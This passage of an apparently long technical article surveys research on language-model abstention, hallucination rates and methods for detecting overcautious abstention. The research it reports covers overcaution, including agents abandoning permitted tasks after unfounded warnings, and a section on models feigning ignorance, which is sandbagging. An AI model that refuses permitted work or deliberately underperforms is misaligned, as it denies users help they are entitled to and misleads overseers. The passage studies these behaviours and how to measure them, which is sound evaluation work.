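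Google's models changed in the other way. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and score imply a hallucination rate of about 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowered this by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Carbon's rate is 11%. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but rarely guesses, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

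Without the training recipe, nobody outside Google can tell from the scores what caused this change. Training with a ternary reward could have had this effect, but so could supervised examples of abstention, different training data or hidden instructions to be careful.

The hallucination rates of Anthropic's models rose over the same period, from 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April to 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Their wrong answers rose much less, from about 20 per 100 questions to about 24. The hallucination rate also depends on how much a model knows. If two models each give 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, but one gets 50 right and the other 80, their hallucination rates are 20% and 50%.

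Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. At an error penalty of 1, these cancel out, so the score did not change. At a penalty of 4, the score would have fallen by 5.4 points.

At that penalty, abstaining on every question would have scored higher than every model in the table except Carbon. But the prompt did not state such a penalty, and the models might have abstained more if it had. The last column therefore describes their usual behaviour rather than the best they could do.

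### When a low hallucination rate means little

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version of the test, 1%. Its name suggests that it has about a billion parameters, which is too few to store many obscure facts. A model can achieve such a rate by answering almost no questions it is unsure of, or almost no questions at all. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but it was not in the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

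The overall index scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, which can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate 5%. For example, a model with 680 correct answers, 220 wrong ones and 100 abstentions, close to Claude Fable 5.1's results, would get 8.36 points from these two measures. If it correctly answered ten of the questions it had abstained on, its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%. But its hallucination rate would rise from 68.8% to 71.0%, because the same 220 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it did not get right, and its points would fall slightly to 8.35. Training a model to do well on this index would therefore reward some needless abstention, a flaw the net score does not have.

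Scores are hard to compare over time because the test has changed. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and corrected ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new version, although Claude Fable 5.1 gained three points. An easier test therefore doesn't explain the rise from 4.8 to 54, but the exact size of that rise means little. On the first version alone, the best score rose from 4.8 to 44, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026.

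A language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded its graders in August, and scores on the updated tests rose slightly though the models had not changed.

Some scores also combine answers from more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly scientific questions from tests that included *AA-Omniscience*. On those questions, the result reflects Opus 4.8's knowledge and caution.

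### Questions that nobody can answer

A model that admits it doesn't know an obscure fact may still answer a question that has no answer. *AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

- The answer is unknown, as with an unsolved scientific problem.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
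- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in the earlier example.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those in which abstaining was sometimes the right response, and added three of their own. They made the new ones from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question, so a problem about someone's shopping might ask only for the total cost.

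Increasing model size barely improved abstention. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained. Better accuracy did not reliably bring better abstention either. On maths problems with missing information, accuracy and abstention rose together, but on questions with outdated answers, the more accurate models abstained less.

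Third, training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention recall was 24% lower on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning usually improved their accuracy but further reduced their abstention.

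These comparisons can be better evidence about causes than a leaderboard, because each pair shares a starting model. The Tülu 3 models are even better evidence, since their developers released a version from each stage of training. Training after the initial text-prediction stage raised recall on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, lowered recall, which fits the "hallucination tax" described earlier.

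Kirichenko and colleagues also found that precision was generally high, so indiscriminate abstention was not inflating the tested models' recall. A newer model that abstains far more often would need the same check before its high recall could count as an improvement.

The scores also depend on the judge, a small language model called Llama 3.1 8B, which decided whether each reply counted as an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misjudged 12% of abstentions and 12% of other replies, a model that never abstained would appear to have a recall of 12%, and one that always abstained would appear to have a recall of 88%. But the reported results range from close to zero to close to 100%, so the judge's error rate must vary between datasets. Comparing models on one dataset is therefore safer than comparing results between datasets.

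### Do the 2025 findings still hold?

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They drew the unanswerable questions from many of the datasets used in *AbstentionBench* and defined abstention similarly. They matched each group of unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so a model could not succeed just by recognising a suspicious topic. The models had no access to search in the first round of tests.

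Model size still made little difference. Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters abstained on 53.5% of unanswerable questions, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion on 52.0%, and Qwen3 with 235 billion on 52.8%. Hermes3, another 3-billion-parameter model, abstained most often, at 60.8%, and also answered the fewest answerable questions correctly.

Reasoning harmed abstention much less than before. The reasoning version of Qwen3 abstained on 53.3% of unanswerable questions, half a percentage point more than the ordinary version. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini abstained on 52.3%, and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini on 53.5%. These differences are too small to show an effect in either direction. Reasoning training may hurt abstention less when developers combine it with other training, but two pairs of models whose training methods are mostly undisclosed are too little evidence to establish this.

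The leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models too, and Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows that a reasoning model can hold back from guessing. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on *AA-Omniscience* at one reasoning setting and 43 at the next higher one, so extra reasoning did little harm there. But that test covers facts the model doesn't know, so Carbon's score is weak evidence that it would notice a false premise or ask for missing information, such as the dog's weight.

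### Searching for answers that do not exist

Many chatbots can now search the web. This should help when the information they lack is available, but no search can reveal who will be president of the United States in 2075. Xie and colleagues use this question to illustrate what they call over-searching. A model without search replies that nobody knows, while one with a search tool searches for evidence and may give a name.

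Xie and colleagues also gave the same nine models a search tool that retrieved passages from Wikipedia, with up to ten searches per question. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while average abstention on unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. They report these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.

Much of the loss comes from one model, Hermes3, which abstained on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and on 27.5% with it. The table shows the average abstention rates with and without Hermes3.

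| Kind of question | Example | All nine, no search | All nine, search | Other eight, no search | Other eight, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing or ambiguous detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

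Search made almost no difference to how often the other eight models recognised that an answer was unknown. They did somewhat worse with search on ambiguous questions and questions with false premises, perhaps because a search for the capital of Georgia returns a page about Tbilisi or Atlanta that seems to answer the question. But the models rarely abstained on such questions even without search, which is a larger problem.

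Whether search is worth this loss depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If 10 of every 100 questions are unanswerable, search would add about 12 correct answers and less than one failure to abstain, based on the averages for all nine models. The balanced test gives unanswerable questions much more weight than this.

Running many searches is harder to justify. With o4-mini, the first search improved accuracy the most, and the gains stopped after about seven. As Xie and colleagues raised the limit to 19 searches, abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling and the cost per correct response kept rising. Increasing reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled that cost, while accuracy rose by only half a point and abstention fell by 1.2 points. With about 600 questions of each type, both changes could be due to chance.

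Models also abstained considerably more often when the retrieved passages included evidence that a question had no answer. Web pages usually report what people know, so a search for something unknown tends to return related facts instead of a statement that nobody knows. A model that treats these facts as partial progress may search again. Xie and colleagues found that this repeated searching built up over the turns of a conversation.

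Language models judged these replies as well. Three judges agreed on 92.3% of decisions about abstention but matched human decisions only 84% of the time, so their agreement partly reflects shared mistakes. The comparison with and without search is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judge graded both, although the wording of a question can also change how often a model abstains. The definition of abstention matters most for ambiguous questions. The reply "Tbilisi, if you mean the country" is helpful and correct, but one judge might count the condition as an abstention and another might count the reply as a definite answer to a question that has no definite answer.

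## How to detect overcautious abstention

Users notice wrong answers but rarely notice when a model withholds a correct one, so a model that abstains too often looks safe. Needless and justified abstentions also look the same in its logs. Training curves can mislead too, because average reward may rise during abstention collapse while coverage falls to almost nothing. Testers therefore have to check for over-abstention specifically, usually by working out what would have happened if the model had answered.

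### Counting needless abstentions

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the over-abstention rate.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. In the invented example below, a model abstains on 90% of the unanswerable ones and 20% of the answerable ones, and only the mix changes.

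| Unanswerable / answerable questions | Abstentions on each | Recall | False-abstention rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 450 / 100 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 50 / 950 | 45 / 190 | 90% | 20% | 19% |

A model whose abstentions are precise on a balanced test may still have low precision in use if nearly all its users' questions are answerable. The false-abstention rate doesn't depend on the share of questions that are answerable.

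*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator of recall, so its recall figures cannot be compared with recall as defined above.

All three rates are based on the question and don't account for what the model knows. If a model abstains on an obscure but answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, its false-abstention rate still rises. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) instead uses "abstain accuracy", which counts an abstention as correct if the model would have answered wrongly. Testers using this measure have to find out what the model would have answered.

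### Forcing an answer

The forced-answer test makes a model answer the questions on which it abstained. Suppose that at λ = 1 a model abstains on 500 questions, which fall into two groups with very different accuracy, and gets 42% right overall when forced. Although this average is below Chow's threshold of 50%, abstaining was overcautious for one of the groups if the model's accuracy on that group is above 50%.

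| Model's confidence | Questions | Correct when forced | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 90% | +160 |
| Low | 300 | 10% | −240 |
| All | 500 | 42% | −80 |

Abstaining on the 300 questions saved 240 points, and abstaining on the 200 lost 160. A tester should therefore group forced answers by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with the threshold. If the penalty were λ = 9, answering the 200 questions would gain nothing on average, and at any higher penalty the model would be right to abstain on them too.

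The tester has to set the bands before checking the answers, because otherwise lucky guesses look like knowledge. A model that knows nothing about 300 four-option questions will still get about 75 right by guessing.

Asking each question several times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If a model has an even chance on a question, it will get at least eight of ten attempts right about 5% of the time. Consistent errors are a more serious problem. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each of 100 questions, with equal confidence on all of them, and 60 of its answers are right. Repeated sampling would suggest 60 needless abstentions. But it doesn't measure whether the model can tell those 60 from the other 40, and if the model can't, it should abstain on all 100 under Chow's rule at λ = 4.

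Kumaran and colleagues asked models the same 1,000 factual questions twice, each with four options. The models had to answer the first time, but the second time they were given a fifth option, to abstain. The last column below is calculated from the study's totals, on the assumption that when a model answered the second time, it gave the same answer as before.

| Model | Correct when forced | Correct / wrong / abstained when free | Accuracy of free answers | Implied accuracy on abstained questions |
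|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6 / 31.2 / 27.2% | 57% | 50% |

The abstentions were only weakly selective. GPT-4o would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it abstained on, compared with 69% of those it did answer. At λ = 1, abstaining lowered its score by about 11 points per 100 questions relative to answering everything. Abstaining would have raised its score only at a penalty above about 1.5, and DeepSeek's only above about 1.9. These estimates are rough, because models sometimes changed their preferred answer once they could abstain. They are also averages, so abstaining may have been clearly right or clearly wrong for some groups of questions.

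### Changing the penalty

A model that responds properly to penalties for errors should answer more questions when the penalty is smaller. A tester can state different penalties in the prompt and plot coverage against the error rate. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this with 11 frontier models of the time on school maths, medical and graduate science questions. They raised the penalty from 1 to 100, told the models they could abstain and asked them to maximise their score. At every penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that always answers and is 90% accurate loses about nine points per question on average.

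Those models answered too often, but the same method can detect models that abstain too often. The simplest check is to tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. Guessing then can't lower its score, so every abstention on an answerable question gives up a chance of a point. However, a model that still abstains may be ignoring the stated penalty, and might respond to one actually applied in training.

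Mohamadi and colleagues also trained separate models with different penalties, which allows a stricter comparison. The table shows scores per 100 competition maths problems for three versions of Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from their rates of correct and wrong answers.

| Penalty when scored | Trained at λ = 0 | Trained at λ = 1 | Trained at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 62.9 |
| 1 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 60.1 |
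| 5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 49.1 |
| 10 | −25.4 | 25.1 | 35.4 |

The model trained at λ = 10 abstains on 34% of problems. This is too cautious for a user whose true penalty is 5, because the model trained at λ = 1 scores seven points higher at that penalty. The λ = 10 model is the better choice only when the penalty is above about 7.

The model trained at λ = 0 can also stand in for a forced-answer test. That model solved well under half of the problems on which the λ = 1 model abstained, and about three quarters of those on which the λ = 10 model abstained. The thresholds for answering are 50% and 91%, so on average both models were right to abstain. But the λ = 10 model's abstentions could still include many problems that it would almost always solve, as in the example of the 500 questions. Mohamadi and colleagues report only group averages, so we can't tell whether they do.

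Measuring coverage separately for easy and hard problems gives an earlier warning. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained at λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. A model trained at λ = 20 eventually abstained on everything. Overall abstention would have been high in both runs, so only the separate measurements show that the first model had learned to answer the easy puzzles.

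Coverage curves show that a different policy would score better, but not which abstentions were needless. Training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has a separate problem. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model adjusted in the right direction but only weakly, and did not match the models trained for a single penalty.

### Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions

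A model might abstain because a question looks difficult or concerns an unfamiliar subject. To rule this out, a tester can make two versions of each question that differ only in whether an answer is available.

Wilcox and colleagues tested abstention with two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research. The first version offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The second replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. They gave each version three times to eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families.

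When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra's rate rose the most, by 11.1 points to about 74%. The change was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Astra's recall was 74%, but the pairs show that it abstained nearly as often when the answer was available to it, so its abstention precision was only about 54%. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have revealed this overcaution. Astra still had the best overall score of the eight models, with 54.1% of its responses counted as correct. A model that always abstained would have scored 50%, because abstaining was right in half the cases.

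These results don't establish that Astra was overcautious. If it did not know an obscure finding about the Arctic, it could not have noticed that the correct option was missing, and abstaining may have been the best choice in both versions of the question. Forcing it to answer the first version would help distinguish ignorance from excessive caution. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because language models wrote and checked the questions.

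Stricter scoring of pairs gives credit only if the model answers the answerable version correctly and abstains on the other, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports this "dual accuracy" for LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. On questions that did not fit the image, a prompt encouraging caution raised correct abstention from 78.1% to 97.1%. Accuracy on the answerable versions fell from 76.3% to 63.0%, and dual accuracy fell slightly, from 53.4% to 52.3%. The prompt made the model more reluctant to answer but no better at telling the two versions apart.

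On another set of image questions, the same kind of prompt raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 93.8% but cut accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%. Reporting only the abstention figures would make the prompt look very successful.

### Recovering a model's threshold from its choices

If a model records both its confidence and whether it abstained, a tester can estimate the confidence it requires before it will answer. Kumaran and colleagues took each model's confidence from its forced answers, before they mentioned abstention. They used the probability the model gave to its chosen option, adjusted with the help of 1,000 other questions so that it matched the model's accuracy. They then fitted the formula

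P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × ease),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and ease is how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is zero. For DeepSeek, that expression is 4.364 − 5.461 × confidence − 0.481 × ease. At the average ease of 0.65, it reaches zero at a confidence of 74%, which is DeepSeek's implicit threshold.

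The last column comes from a further experiment, in which the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. A threshold T corresponds to an error penalty of T/(1 − T), so a tester can compare the model's behaviour with the penalty its users face for errors.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching penalty | Stated threshold at which it answers half the time when 80% confident |
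|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 3.3 | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 2.9 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 67.5% | 2.1 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 0.6 | 54% |

If a wrong answer loses one point, the first three models abstain too often and Gemma abstains too rarely. GPT-4o's figure is doubtful, though, because the coefficients Kumaran and colleagues report for a fit with confidence alone give a threshold of 56%, which corresponds to a penalty of only 1.3 points.

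The threshold is also not a sharp cutoff. According to the fitted formula, DeepSeek still abstains about 27% of the time when it is 92% confident. Even a model with a suitable threshold can abstain needlessly on many questions if it applies that threshold inconsistently.

The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. A model that believed the warning should have lowered its confidence. If it thought that 30% of the questions had no correct option, an initial confidence of 80% would drop to 56%. A tester who used the original 80% would overestimate the model's threshold.

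In the experiment with stated thresholds, a model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. All four models fell short, GPT-4o by the most. But the wording of the instruction had a large effect, and the same model could look reckless or cautious depending on the paraphrase. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at stated thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate.

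To test whether confidence drives these choices or only correlates with them, Kumaran and colleagues also altered Gemma's internal activations. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and on 25 where that preference was slight. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages, in varying amounts, while the model processed 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% without any intervention.

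A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how confidence translated into abstention. This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in being right, because the researchers chose the examples partly by how attractive the option to abstain was.

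The intervention also works as a kind of forced-answer test. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as coverage rose from 33.5% to 93.0%, which implies that about half of the additional answers were correct. At a penalty of λ = 1, these answers would gain almost nothing, and at any higher penalty they would lose points. The large drop in abstention therefore does not mean that the original abstentions were needless.

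### Evidence from inside the model

A model may abstain even when it contains information that the question is answerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores of the most likely word for starting an answer and the most likely word for starting an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

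They then looked for the parts of each model that affect this comparison. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between words, and to each layer that processes words separately. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open or closed. Parts whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promoted answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open promoted abstention. Together these made up a median of 5.2% of a model's parts. Those that promoted answering tended to come earlier in the model.

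Moderately strengthening the parts that promote answering cut the average false-abstention rate from 32% to 21%, but it also raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 42%. This only moved the models along a tradeoff between the two errors.

A small network that took the contributions of these parts as input reduced false abstention from 32% to 12.7% and raised the accuracy of decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 percentage points. The chance of ranking an answerable question above an unanswerable one also rose by 0.08, so the gain did not come only from a better cutoff. In many of the original false abstentions, therefore, the model contained usable information that the question was answerable. The network also improved on the models' own decisions on two datasets it had not seen in training.

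This method still can't identify over-abstention as Chow's rule defines it. Nguyen and colleagues trained their network to recognise answerable questions and did not study wrong answers to them. If the network classifies a question about an obscure birthday as answerable, the model may still get the date wrong.

Internal signals also depend on why a question is unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues searched LLaVA's activations for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, then used them to detect unanswerable questions in new tests. The features worked best when a question did not fit the image or the options did not fit the question, and worst when the options were sensible but the correct one was missing, as in the Arctic test. A detector that works on one kind of question may therefore miss needless abstentions on another.

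Kumaran and colleagues found a sign that some abstention has little to do with whether the answer would be right. Gemma's activations, recorded before it was told it could abstain, predicted its later abstentions with a ranking score of 0.77, even after the researchers removed everything that two measures of confidence could explain. After the same removal, a signal trained to predict correctness scored only 0.51, about the same as chance. The researchers don't know what the extra information in the activations represents. If it is unrelated to whether an answer would be right, a model that relies on it will abstain needlessly on some questions.

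### Changing the words but not the facts

A model should make the same decision when given two descriptions of the same facts. If it abstains after one and acts after the other, at least one decision is wrong. A tester can find this inconsistency without knowing which decision is correct, but should also test each wording several times to see how much the model's decisions vary by chance.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested agents on seven document tasks where a legal restriction meant they should not act. One version expressed the restriction as an explicit warning, and the other stated the facts plainly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro abstained every time after the warning and never after the plain description. GPT-5.4 abstained 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the description, and Gemini 3 Flash 43% and 14%. Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant,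 and it disappeared in a second set of tasks that involved publishing documents. These results show that wording can matter a great deal, but seven tasks per test are too few to show how often it does.

Warnings can also make agents abstain when there is no real restriction. In 51 pairs of tasks, unfounded warnings stopped the agents from completing 10–28% of the tasks that they completed without a warning. When the prompt also told the agents to put caution first, this rose to 41–86%. Gemini had the largest increase, although it completed 96% of the tasks that had no warning under either prompt. A test containing only tasks without warnings would have missed the problem.

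Pressure from a user can also cause overcautious abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages containing the correct answer, then had a user insist on a wrong one and ask for confirmation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss abstained in 8.3% of these cases, compared with 0.4% when nobody suggested an answer. When the passages were related but did not contain the answer, insistence raised its abstention rate by 41 percentage points, though abstaining may have been right in those cases. Gemma's rate barely changed.

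The request to confirm may itself explain the result, because a model that replied that it could not confirm the user's claim might have been counted as abstaining even if it was only declining to agree. Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this from the effect of pressure. A better test would have the user insist without asking for confirmation.

### When a model feigns ignorance

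The forced-answer test assumes that a model answers as accurately as it can when it isn't allowed to abstain. This was a reasonable assumption for the collapsed models whose forced answers were still mostly right. It would fail for a model that had learned to answer below its ability, for example because training had rewarded it for appearing less capable.

Such a model could abstain on a question and then answer wrongly when forced. The tester would see low forced accuracy and conclude that the abstention was justified. Repeating the question would not help if the model answered wrongly every time, and sorting by stated confidence would not help if it also reported low confidence. High forced accuracy is therefore strong evidence that a model could have answered, while low forced accuracy is weaker evidence that it could not. Low accuracy can also have innocent causes, such as an unfamiliar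 answer format.

A model that feigns ignorance by avoiding correct answers can be detected if it scores below chance. On 200 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random should get about 50 right. If it gets only 20 right, it is probably identifying many of the correct answers and avoiding them. This test would not detect a model that deliberately answered at random.

A tester can rely less on the model's cooperation by comparing the model with an earlier version, or with one trained under a different reward, as in the maths experiments above. If the other version reliably answers questions on which the model abstains, the abstentions deserve further investigation, though the model may really have lost the knowledge. Testers can also use internal probes, since a probe could still separate true conclusions from false ones in models that had learned to bluff. But such a probe might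 not work on a model that conceals its knowledge in some other way.

### Testing without known answers

Many questions that users ask have no answer key. A tester can still tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and count how often it abstains, or reword a question and check whether the model's decision to answer changes. If the tester knows that a set of questions can be answered, even without knowing the answers, they can also measure the false-abstention rate on those questions, or remove a necessary detail from each one and compare the model's decisions on the two versions. None of these tests can distinguish needless caution from sensible abstention by a model that lacks the knowledge.

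Answerable questions alone can also limit how often an added stopping rule interrupts a model needlessly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's reasoning and stop it when they become too frequent. To set the limit, they run the model on n well-posed questions and record the highest frequency that each one reaches. With a tolerance of α, the limit is the k-th smallest of these values, where

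k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 questions and a tolerance of 5%, k is 95. The rule then has at most a 5% chance of stopping the model on a new well-posed question, provided that the new question is exchangeable with the others. This requires no unanswerable examples and works with models whose internal states are hidden. However, the 5% limit does not cover the model's own abstentions, and the needless stops could all fall on one kind of question.

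Threshold recovery needs questions with known answers to calibrate the model's confidence, but it can then use new questions without known answers if they resemble the calibration set. Forced answers always need checking. A developer can limit this work by drawing a random sample of abstentions from each confidence band and having people find the correct answers. With 100 questions in a band where the model is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that abstaining was needless at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, but not at λ = 9, where it is 90%.
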